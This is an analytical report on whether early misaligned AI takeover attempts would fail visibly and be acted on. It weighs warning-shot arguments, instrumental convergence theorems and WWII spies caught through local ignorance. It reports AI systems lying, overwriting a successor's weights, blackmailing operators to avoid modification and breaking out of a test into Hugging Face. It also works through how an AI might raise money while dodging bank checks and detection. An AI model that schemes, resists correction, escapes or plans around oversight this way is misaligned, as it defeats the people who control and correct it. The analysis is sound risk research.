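Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most confident version of this view. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that "superintelligences don't give warning shots," because an AI able to become superintelligent and kill everyone isn't the sort that makes clumsy mistakes and leaves people a last chance to shut it down. They think any disaster that did serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much dumber AI, and people might then draw the wrong lesson from it.

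It is hard to dispute that a system far beyond human ability would avoid visible mistakes. It could still be ignorant of many things, but it would have many plans to choose from and could leave a wide margin for error. The argument is much weaker for the first systems able to attempt a plan at all, which would be only slightly more capable than models that couldn't and would have fewer ways to recover when something went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim doesn't rule out failures by these weaker systems, and they answer "Maybe" when asked whether there will be warning shots.

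A lot depends on when AIs become single-minded enough to wait. Astral Codex Ten asks whether they start to pursue one goal coherently at an IQ of around 150 or around 1,000. If it happens early, most of the AIs that people rely on for help could already be sleeper agents. If it happens late, very capable but muddled systems will be around for a long time, and they might make mistakes that a sensible plotter would avoid.

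People might also get a warning without a failed plan. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan says he expects a clear warning sign before it is too late. If there isn't one, he thinks it will most likely be because people weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement. People can test what an AI can do without waiting for it to make a reckless move, although a deceptive AI might do badly on purpose.

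### Being wrong about what one knows

The reply about the backflip assumes that the AI knows what it can't do. Such limits are easy to recognize with backflips, but titotal's flat-earth AI wouldn't avoid plans that depended on a flat earth, and it would see no need to check. Suppose a plan depends on ten mistaken beliefs and the AI has a 95% chance of suspecting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it suspects all ten is about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

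A robust plan gives an AI some protection even against knowledge gaps it hasn't noticed, because spare time and money help with many kinds of surprises. The AI can deliberately avoid or fill a gap only once it has noticed it.

The same problem affects the order-of-abilities argument. To judge whether a takeover would work, an AI needs to know about the guards, the banks and how people would react, and it may be ignorant about all of these. A vague sense that it lacks this knowledge is enough to make it wait. But at some point it has to decide that its chances have become good, and a false belief could lead it to decide this too early. Developers can measure an AI's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right, on questions with known answers, but they can't do this for takeovers because there are no past cases to test it on.

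If several AIs judge their chances of success, the first to act has probably overestimated its own. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose twenty independently trained models each have a 40% chance of success, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the most optimistic model will put its chance at about 59%. With three models, the figure is about 48%. The effect is therefore much smaller if, as Hubinger expected, there are only a few really different systems.

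Good security could weaken the effect further. If companies stop the overconfident systems before they can try anything, the first real attempt comes later, from a more capable AI.

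## The case that failures would come and be missed or shrugged off

A third group agrees with titotal that early systems will blunder, but doubts that people will respond well. They expect people to take the blunder for a software bug, a criminal's hack or a chatbot playing a part, or else to understand it and carry on as before. Misreadings lower *v*, the chance that an attempt fails visibly. To allow for inaction, the formula in the opening section needs another quantity. Let *r* be the chance that a visible failure leads people to do enough to stop later attempts. The chance that an adequate response comes before the first success is then

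*vr*/(*vr* + *s*)

If *v* is 20% and *s* is 5%, as before, the chance falls from 80% to 67% when people respond well half the time, and to 29% when they respond well one time in ten.

### The collective shrug

Yudkowsky and Soares recall on the website of If Anyone Builds It that around 2010, people sometimes argued the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its makers or trying to escape. By August 2025, when they wrote this, AI systems had done both in tests. One OpenAI model had lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Other systems had tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity responded with a collective shrug.

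Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that each event happened in the least worrying way possible. The AIs tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, in contrived laboratory scenarios, and may only have been role-playing. Developers also have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect experts ever to agree on what a single observation means.

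They also expect alarm to wear off as AIs try harder and more competently to escape, because each new attempt will seem like old news. By the time one works, it will be too late to react. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

If people get used to failures, *r* in the formula falls with each one. Suppose they have a 50% chance of responding adequately to the first visible failure, 25% to the second, 12.5% to the third and so on. The chance of an adequate response before the first success is then about 52%, compared with 67% if *r* stays at 50%. Most of that 52% comes from the first failure, so people can't count on later failures to prompt an adequate response.

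However, it was reasonable to dismiss some of the early failures. A model that acts out an escape in an artificial test gives much weaker evidence than one that breaks out of a real company's systems, and someone who ignored the first could take the second seriously without contradicting themselves. The Lemoine effect occurs only if people stop distinguishing between the two.

A large shock might also push people in the wrong direction. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to hurry to build a better pandemic-defence AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID-19. As of August 2025, the riskiest experiments, which make viruses deadlier or more contagious, continued largely unrestricted around the world. Experts still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but even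 a small chance that one did might seem reason enough to stop such experiments.

### Apollo 1

Engineers have sometimes learned a great deal from a single disaster. On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three crew members of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and found a probable cause, a silver-plated copper wire near a leaky coolant line. A door had worn away the wire's insulation as it opened and closed. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. The crew couldn't open the hatch until they vented the cabin, and the controls for that were behind the fire. Six of the seven Apollo missions that NASA later sent to land on the moon did so.

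According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies can't find out exactly what went wrong inside a model that misbehaves, so they retrain it until the behaviour is rare. Chatbots' flattery was still a problem months after well-publicised cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad but don't know that the poison is mercury.

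The comparison somewhat overstates how much the cause matters. NASA found only a probable cause, but it could still make the cabin less flammable, which would reduce the danger from another fire, whatever started it. An AI company can similarly improve its security and monitoring without knowing why a model tried to get out. But unlike a spark, a plotting AI might look for another way out, and closing only the route it used may not stop the plotting.

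### A clumsy AI against a clumsy response

Most AI takeover stories feature a brilliant AI because their writers assume that people would defend themselves fairly well. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov argues that writers should also consider an AI that is only slightly better than people at the relevant tasks, facing people who respond very badly.

The evidence is a few embarrassing accidents. At OpenAI, human raters gave sexually explicit text very low scores, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep during the training run and noticed only when it was over. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her messages.

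Kendiukhov imagines an AI that works with human sympathisers on a supervirus. The research is slow and takes many experiments, and the participants describe some of it in public blog posts. The people who care can't stop it, and those who could are busy, have heard that the concern is overblown, or are helping. Kendiukhov thinks the AI is much less likely to need to secretly manipulate people into helping than most stories suggest, because some will volunteer out of excitement, conviction or greed.

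This scenario would undo much of the optimist case without requiring the AI to know more. An AI with willing helpers can ask them how a bank checks large transfers. It can also fail repeatedly while it learns, because nobody penalizes it for getting caught. Even if titotal's premise holds and the AI can't learn without a serious risk of giving itself away, being caught would no longer stop it.

The accidents are weak evidence for something this extreme. People noticed all of them, and none involved an AI that was trying to hurt anyone. Failing to watch a training run is a much smaller lapse than letting somebody make a supervirus in public. One reader pointed out that an AI without overwhelming abilities would find it harder to kill everyone, and that AI research relies on a lot of things working. A clumsy catastrophe might stop AI progress by wrecking chip factories and laboratories, but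 leave survivors. Another reader hoped for a near miss with severe damage that would make organisations more careful.

titotal has a version of this problem too. It's not obvious why the people in *Slopworld 2035*, whose downfall comes from hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism, would respond sensibly to a failed AI rebellion. The best answer is probably that a rebellion gives them an enemy, whereas a gradual decline in quality doesn't.

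### What a warning has to do

Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development tried in 2026 to work out which disasters would lead to effective action. By their account, a successful warning has to meet these conditions:

- It is likely to happen, and to happen early enough for people to prevent something worse.
- People feel its effects. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to panic buying and queues for petrol, although it never touched the pipeline's controls. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 made little lasting impression outside the security world.
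- It is sudden. People may get used to a danger that grows in small steps, as they have with armed drones.
- It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
- People blame AI for it, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It turns them against further AI development, instead of making them want more AI for protection.
- A legitimate response is ready, and people in a position to promote it are already doing so.

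A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would easily meet the condition about feeling the effects, but might not meet the ones about blame and backlash. Researchers haven't settled where the 1918 influenza came from, and showing that AI had helped design a virus would be even harder. People would also want AI to help fight the disease. The advocates think an attack on infrastructure would be easier to link to AI, but it might not surprise anyone, and companies would offer AI as the defence. The advocates conclude that there may well be no warning that leads to an appropriate response.

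They were mostly considering misuse and military technology, and a failed takeover attempt would meet some of their conditions better. Once people had traced it to an AI with its own aims, they could hardly blame it entirely on a terrorist or a foreign government. It would also be harder to persuade them that more powerful AI was the answer, though some people would surely try. The attempt would have more trouble meeting the condition of surprise, because the more often people read about AI systems escaping from tests, the less a real escape will surprise them, even if it is much more serious.

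Another argument is that ambiguous warnings have become more likely than early writers on AI safety expected, and that people should prepare for them. Besides titotal's worry about stronger rivals, frequent retraining gives a weak model a reason to act early, because it might lose its goals before it is capable of a takeover. Modern systems are also very good at some things and bad at others, so a system might overestimate its chances of taking over. If progress stalled or slowed, there would be more time for such mistakes.

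This argument is more hopeful about governments, which are bad at acting on speculative dangers but better at reacting to events. If the response to a warning could easily be good or bad, deciding beforehand what would count as a warning and what to do about it could help a lot. It would also make an awkward event harder to explain away. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that preparation matters, and point out that after the September 11 attacks the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse.

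### The response to July 2026

Events soon tested the third view. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Further disclosures of unauthorised hacks by AI agents followed, and the political response was substantial.

Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to make large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require these companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the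 Hugging Face intrusion as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical.

But the intrusion didn't inspire the bill. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the break-in. The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in a test, so it isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report it. A kill switch is useful only to someone who knows which system to turn off, and when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it didn't know whose models had broken in. The episode meets the condition that a response should be ready beforehand, but it also shows that a ready response may not suit the event well.

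The US government had acted more forcefully in June, before the intrusion. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Lieu complained that Washington had to improvise with a trade tool never designed for AI emergencies. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were unavailable for several weeks, and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This is probably better evidence than the bill that failures would not be shrugged off, since officials restricted the companies without waiting for a disaster. But they were worried about cyberattacks, and they might not respond the same way to evidence that an AI had plans of its own.

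The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Notebookcheck, their reasons were the prospect of AI companies soon automating AI research and the competitive pressure that keeps any company or country from slowing down first. The letter's central passage doesn't mention the intrusions.

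Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face intrusion when he called for a slowdown on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names it as one of two things that changed his mind, along with AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He admits that the intrusion is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He asked AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same.

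Amodei had said that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent danger, so a minor incident helped to move somebody influential. But he had worried about AI for years, unlike the dismissive people whose minds Kokotajlo thought a frightening event would have to change. Others drew different lessons from the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* puts the responsibility on the people who had trained the models to find security holes and then removed some of the safeguards. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

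OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after the intrusion, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. In August Lieu called for Congress to pass his bill by the end of the year, but by the beginning of December Congress had enacted neither the bill nor a law like the one Amodei wanted. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

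Four and a half months is a short time for Congress to consider a new kind of law, but AI may advance a lot in that time. Democratic leaders have supported calls for legislation and will control both chambers from January, though the White House may resist. The six-to-twelve-month period that Amodei warned about begins in March.

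## How much special knowledge a plan to gain resources needs

The public's response matters only if a misaligned AI's early plans fail visibly. Optimists expect them to, because the plans would depend on facts the AI doesn't know. But the AI would probably start by gathering resources that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money. It can recognize that money would help without knowing much about the world, though obtaining money may take a lot more knowledge.

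### Aims that suit almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep others from changing their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals are likely to share many instrumental ones. An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help with something else. For example, an AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on a particular island would still have a reason to stay switched on. It could also count faster with more computers and get further without interference, and money and allies would help with both.

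This makes an AI's behaviour easier to predict for people who don't know its final goal. It also lets the AI start collecting money before it has chosen a plan or learned about the guards and clerks that the plan would have to get past. But a company that doesn't know what its AI ultimately wants can still watch its bank accounts and computers.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Its action determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gets as much reward as possible over time.

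Turner and colleagues define power roughly as how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In their main example, an agent can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right, or shut down, which leaves it in a single state forever. It can settle in either of two states in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room, where it can also move back and forth between two. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

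Their theorem holds even if the rewards aren't random. Take any set of rewards that makes the left-hand room the best choice, and swap the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms. The right-hand room is now the best choice, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left, and more. So across all the ways of shuffling the rewards, the right-hand room is the best choice at least as often as the left. Shutdown is the best choice much less often when an agent that stays on can reach many other states. If it could settle in any of nine others, only one shuffle in ten would put the highest reward on shutdown.

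The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents that care about the long run would gather resources. A bigger limitation here is that their theorem is about optimal policies, which are the best ones for the world as it really is. The model allows for chance, but an optimal policy always reflects the correct odds. An agent that follows one acts as if it had no knowledge gaps except how chance events will turn out, so the theorem can't show that a real AI would overcome its gaps in knowledge.

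Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents usually can't observe everything relevant to a real-world task, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They leave both problems to future work but expect their main conclusions to hold. An agent with limited knowledge might well still prefer to keep its options open, but it can be wrong about which actions do that. For example, an AI might open another bank account to give itself more options, and the bank might then look more closely at the account it already had.

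### Whether an AI would go after power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have but not sensible to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources.

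Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would be biased towards keeping its desires, acts that allow more choices later, and acts that leave less to chance. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

The bias against chance is interesting because it depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent gives the possible outcomes of an act the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. If its desire for each outcome is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the standard deviation of the act's expected value is proportional to

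√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are chosen at random. Every act then has the same value on average, but the value of an act with a certain outcome varies twice as much as the value of an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act whose value varies more is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. An AI that didn't know how banks would treat it would see many possible outcomes of a scheme to get money, so on these assumptions it would be a little less likely to try. The effect may be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable one and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

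One critic thought that most random goals would give an agent reason to start by getting better technology or more resources, if it could. Gallow answered that this case involves two opposing biases, because more plans begin with such a step but those plans also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias was stronger. The critic replied that Gallow's comparisons between complete plans overlook what the plans have in common. Any two itineraries might be equally likely to suit a traveller with random tastes, but most itineraries could still begin with a trip to the airport. Similarly, most of the best plans might begin with getting better technology, even if neither bias applied because the world was fully predictable and the technology didn't add to the number of choices.

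In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad asks how badly an AI would want power. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting a takeover has to show that AIs would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point, and note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

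Thorstad also argues that the theorem's way of counting goals is misleading. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so people could deal with the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might instead notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then the number of states an agent can reach is not much of a guide to whether it would avoid shutdown either.

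This is a strong objection to the counting, but a weaker one to the original idea. An AI that wants to count sand has an obvious reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, since it can't count sand in either.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and against Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He shows that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second would, and more. The agent is almost certain to choose the first if it improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals are. Having more money, energy or computing power comes close to this, though real choices usually involve giving something up.

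Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will prefer in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any of three outcomes prefers the first position, because it can rule out the fourth and be certain of satisfaction. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

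He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power, which would help with nearly any goal. It may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The first AIs able to attempt a takeover would probably face those risks and tradeoffs. If so, the theory is least informative about the AIs this report is about.

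Gallow and Thorstad give reasons to doubt that an AI would want to take over. These don't directly support the optimists' first premise, because the argument about ignorance assumes an AI that wants to take over.

### Getting the money

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with many other goals. But knowing this doesn't help anyone file a return, because they still need to know which expenses count, where the receipts are and when it is due.

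An AI that wanted money would have the same sort of problem. Suppose it decided to sell a service online. It would soon need to know things like these:

| What the AI needs | What it can look up | What it might not know |
|---|---|---|
| A bank account | Banks check customers' identities and ask who controls a company | What makes this bank ask for more documents |
| A client | A person or company has to be responsible for the contract | Who at the client really approves new suppliers |
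| Payment | Customers can dispute card payments, and companies often pay weeks after getting an invoice | How long this payment firm holds back a new seller's money |
| A way to spend the money | Banks look out for unusual transfers | What this bank considers unusual |

The facts in the middle column are public, so a model trained on much of the internet would probably know them. The facts in the right column vary by organisation, and banks keep some of them secret so that fraudsters can't plan around them.

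People often start businesses without special knowledge and learn what they need by asking, or by making mistakes and apologising. If a bank freezes an honest trader's account, she can call and send a copy of her passport. An AI posing as a trader could call too, but the bank would ask questions, and a wrong answer could turn a routine check into an investigation.

An AI could still get money despite these obstacles. It might persuade a person to open the account, in which case it would need to know less about banks and more about that person. It might also try to get computing power directly, and so need less money. And an AI that already bought supplies for a company would have an account, contracts and suppliers who expected to hear from it, so it could avoid most of the obstacles in the table.

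A rich AI would still be a long way from a takeover, because people can freeze accounts and seize companies. To gain power that people couldn't take back, it would have to know how particular courts, officials and data-centre staff would react when people tried. Instrumental convergence makes the beginning of a plan easier to choose but doesn't provide this knowledge, and without that knowledge an AI with plenty of money might still fail.

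### Plans that work either way

An AI can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by choosing a robust plan, one that works acceptably whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Suppose it has two ways of getting money. Plan A is to move a large sum out of a company's account, which will probably work if nobody telephones the company to confirm the transfer. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody will. If it is right about that, plan A succeeds 90% of the time, but if somebody does telephone, it succeeds only 5% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

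0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39

Plan B is to earn the money by selling a service, which has a 45% chance of success whether or not anyone phones about large transfers. Plan B is therefore better, even though plan A would be twice as likely to work if the AI's assumption were true. The AI would have to be about 47% sure of the assumption for plan A to be the better choice.

Every extra assumption makes a plan like A less likely to succeed. If the plan needed two independent facts to be true, each with a 40% chance, and still had only a 5% chance of success when either was false, its overall chance of success would fall to about 19%.

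The AI would still benefit from knowing whether anyone will telephone. If it could find out before choosing, it would use plan A when there would be no call and plan B otherwise, and would succeed 63% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.63). Tarsney points out that free information never leaves an agent with fewer options, because the agent can always ignore it. But the AI might get caught finding out how a company checks its transfers. If getting caught would end both plans, the AI should investigate only if the risk is below about 29% (1 − 0.45/0.63 ≈ 0.29). If the risk is higher, it does better to use plan B without investigating.

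This is a real problem for the claim that ignorance makes early plans fail, but plan B, the robust plan in the example, still fails 55% of the time, compared with 61% for plan A. Plan B protects the AI against only one gap in its knowledge. A difficult client or a suspicious payment firm could still make the plan fail, and people might notice.

Robust plans also tend to be slow. Suppose plan A takes one month, plan B takes twelve, and each month there is a 3% chance that people discover the AI and stop it. Plan A's chance of success falls to about 38%, but plan B's falls to 31% (0.45 × 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31), so the AI is now better off risking the telephone call. At this rate, plan B loses its advantage once it takes about five months longer than plan A. If the monthly risk is only 1%, plan B keeps its advantage until it takes about fourteen months longer.

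A robust plan may also raise less money. Selling a service might pay for a few rented computers, while a successful theft might pay for a whole data centre. An AI that feared being overtaken by a rival might decide that the robust plan would not raise enough in time. titotal's worry about stronger rivals is therefore also a reason to expect some AIs to choose fragile plans even when they know of more robust ones.

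The extra months help people only if there is something for them to notice. A small online business that delivers what it promises may look no more suspicious after a year than it did at the start. The AI is more likely to be caught if it has to keep inventing explanations for the same bank or recruiting new helpers, because each conversation gives somebody another chance to notice something wrong.

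## Wartime agents caught by ignorance of everyday facts

Spies in enemy territory also have to keep explaining themselves to strangers, and they are probably the closest human case of capable planners who lack local knowledge. In the autumn of 1940 Germany was preparing to invade Britain, and the Abwehr, its military intelligence service, suddenly needed agents there. Masterman (1972), who had chaired the committee that coordinated Britain's double agents, reports in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that more than 25 landed between September and November, mostly by parachute or small boat. He wrote the book in 1945 as an official report, and thought that perhaps one of the parachutists had escaped capture.

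### An early drink in Lydd

On September 3, 1940, two fishing boats brought four Abwehr agents to the coast of Kent, near Dungeness. One was Carl Meier, a 24-year-old Dutchman. In a popular story, Meier walked into the Rising Sun, a pub in the nearby town of Lydd, and asked for a drink outside legal serving hours. The landlady became suspicious because everyone in Lydd knew the opening hours.

Accounts of this story differ. Fandom's *Karl Heinrich Meier* quotes a 2011 newspaper article that puts the visit at 9 a.m. on a day in October, when Meier was already in custody. Closed Pubs' *Rising Sun* has him arriving at 9:30 and credits an RAF officer. The Few Good Men, a military history site, leaves out the pub and says that Meier started a conversation with an air-raid warden, who asked for his identity card, and that Meier then revealed he had companions by saying "we". Capital Punishment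 UK's *Spies, traitors and saboteurs in the UK and its colonies* doesn't mention a pub either, and says that somebody reported the men's arrival on the beach.

The National Archives holds MI5's papers on Meier's prosecution, but the catalogue entry is only a few lines long and doesn't mention a drink. A 2020 book on the four men has a chapter called "Champagne Cider and a Bath", according to the contents listed by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2020). So Meier may well have asked for cider too early, but it isn't clear that this got him caught.

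### The strangers at Portgordon

Accounts of another landing agree much better. In the early hours of September 30, a German seaplane dropped three agents off the coast of north-east Scotland, and they rowed ashore in a rubber dinghy. Two of them, Karl Drücke and Vera Eriksen, walked to the station in the village of Portgordon. They had to ask what the station was called because wartime rules had removed the name boards, according to GNSRA, a Scottish railway history society. Drücke pointed to Forres on the timetable and pronounced it "Forrest". He then took out a wallet full of banknotes and offered one worth far more than the fare.

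The stationmaster, John Donald, had also noticed that their clothes were damp although it hadn't been raining, according to The Press and Journal. He telephoned the local policeman. These details come from a newspaper and a railway society, not from MI5's files, and may have been embellished over time.

Drücke and Eriksen didn't know where they were, how local people pronounced the name of a town, or what kind of money a passenger would normally hand over. But their foreign accents and wet shoes also gave them away, and neither was a result of ignorance.

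Their companion, Werner Wälti, got as far as Edinburgh. Somebody spotted the dinghy from the air, and police concluded it had probably carried two or three people and began a manhunt. They arrested Wälti at Waverley station when he came to collect a suitcase with a radio in it. According to Capital Punishment UK, the number one on his identity card had an upstroke, as people write it on the Continent.

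Karel Richter parachuted into Hertfordshire in May 1941 and hid in a wood until he thought it was safe to come out. A passing lorry driver then asked him for directions, which he couldn't give. The driver noticed his accent and mentioned him to a policeman, who found Richter carrying maps, a compass and a suspicious amount of money.

### Ration cards and coffee in France

Allied agents in occupied France had the same problem. Georges Bégué was a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported resistance and sabotage abroad. He parachuted into France in 1941 with ration cards that turned out to be invalid, according to campx.ca. Police later arrested him in a trap at a Marseille safe house, not because of the cards.

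People also tell a story about an SOE agent who gave herself away in a café by asking for black coffee, when milk was so scarce that all coffee was served black. The story is usually told without a name, a date or a reference to a file. A newcomer could easily make this mistake, but the story isn't evidence that anyone was arrested for it.

German security police employed specialists to examine the weave of people's clothes, according to The National Archives, so SOE hired tailors who could make clothes typical of particular countries. Later agents also had much more thorough training than Bégué. SOE could improve its preparations partly because agents like him could truthfully report what had gone wrong.

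The Abwehr tried to fill its knowledge gaps by asking an agent in Britain what to put on identity cards. The agent, a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom MI5 called Snow, was working for the British. Snow supplied the name on the card that a parachutist, Josef Jakobs, was carrying when he landed. Masterman says the cards gave MI5 clear evidence for identifying newly arrived agents. Asking someone with local knowledge was sensible, but it made the Abwehr's agents easier to catch.

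### How much ignorance explains

Arrests caused by ignorance make better stories than arrests for most other reasons. The table shows what led to the capture of ten agents whose cases are described by Masterman, Capital Punishment UK or the National Archives. Summer, Tate, Mutt and Jeff are MI5's code names.

| Agent | What led to the capture | Whether a missing local fact mattered |
|---|---|---|
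| Meier | An early drink or a report from the beach, depending on the version | Possibly |
| Summer | Injured himself on landing; arrested within hours | No sign of it |
| Tate | Summer had told MI5 to expect him | No sign of it |
| Drücke and Eriksen | Their questions, money, accents and wet clothes | Yes, in part |
| Wälti | The dinghy, then a manhunt | Perhaps a little |
| Jakobs | Broke his ankle and fired shots to get help | No |
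| Mutt and Jeff | Went to the police and gave themselves up | No |
| Richter | Couldn't give directions; foreign accent | Yes, in part |

Ignorance of a local fact clearly contributed to three of these ten arrests and may have contributed to two more. In each case, something else also looked wrong.

Summer's information about Tate shows how one capture could lead to another. The two had trained together and planned to meet in England, and Summer talked partly because MI5 promised to spare his friend's life. Britain would have been expecting Tate even if he had known everyday facts such as pub opening hours. Mutt and Jeff, two Norwegians, came ashore in April 1941 with orders to start fires and cut power lines. According to The National Archives' *Double agents Mutt and Jeff Sketch of the Scottish coast*, they first contacted the police.

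Local knowledge couldn't protect agents from codebreaking either. In a foreword to Masterman's book, Norman Holmes Pearson, who had worked with British intelligence during the war, writes that intercepted radio messages revealed the existence of new spies. They also showed whether the Germans believed the double agents. In *MI5 in World War II*, the historian Andrew calls the codebreakers' support indispensable. The Abwehr didn't know that the British were reading its messages, but that gap in its knowledge wasn't about everyday life.

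The agents were also badly prepared. Masterman thought that almost none of the parachutists could have contacted Germany by radio without British help, because they lacked the technical knowledge or their sets were faulty. He saw signs of haste everywhere. Each agent had only about £200, apparently on the assumption that the invasion would come within a month or two. Capital Punishment UK's more dramatic explanation is that anti-Nazi officers in the Abwehr deliberately chose unsuitable agents and had incompetent people train them. The results make it hard to tell sabotage from haste, but on either explanation the agents lacked facts that the Abwehr could have found out and taught them. Their failures are therefore better evidence of what happens when planners are in a hurry, or don't want to succeed, than of what a careful planner is unable to learn.

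Finally, the British were looking for spies. In peacetime, a stationmaster might have sold tickets to two foreigners in damp clothes without giving it further thought. In the summer of 1940, nervous citizens all over the country were reporting suspicious strangers. Professional Security points out that most of these scares were unfounded. But a public nervous enough to report many innocent people will also report a man who doesn't know which station he is in.

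### The agents who stayed free

MI5 did extremely well against the agents it knew about. By Andrew's count, it turned 120 German agents into double agents during the war. *Double cross*, a shorter history, says that Britain executed 13 German agents and that more than three times as many actively cooperated with MI5. The counts probably differ in which minor cases they include. Neither shows how many agents made mistakes, because some of the best double agents had never worked sincerely for Germany. The Yugoslav businessman whom MI5 called Tricycle, for example, asked the British for advice as soon as the Germans approached him.

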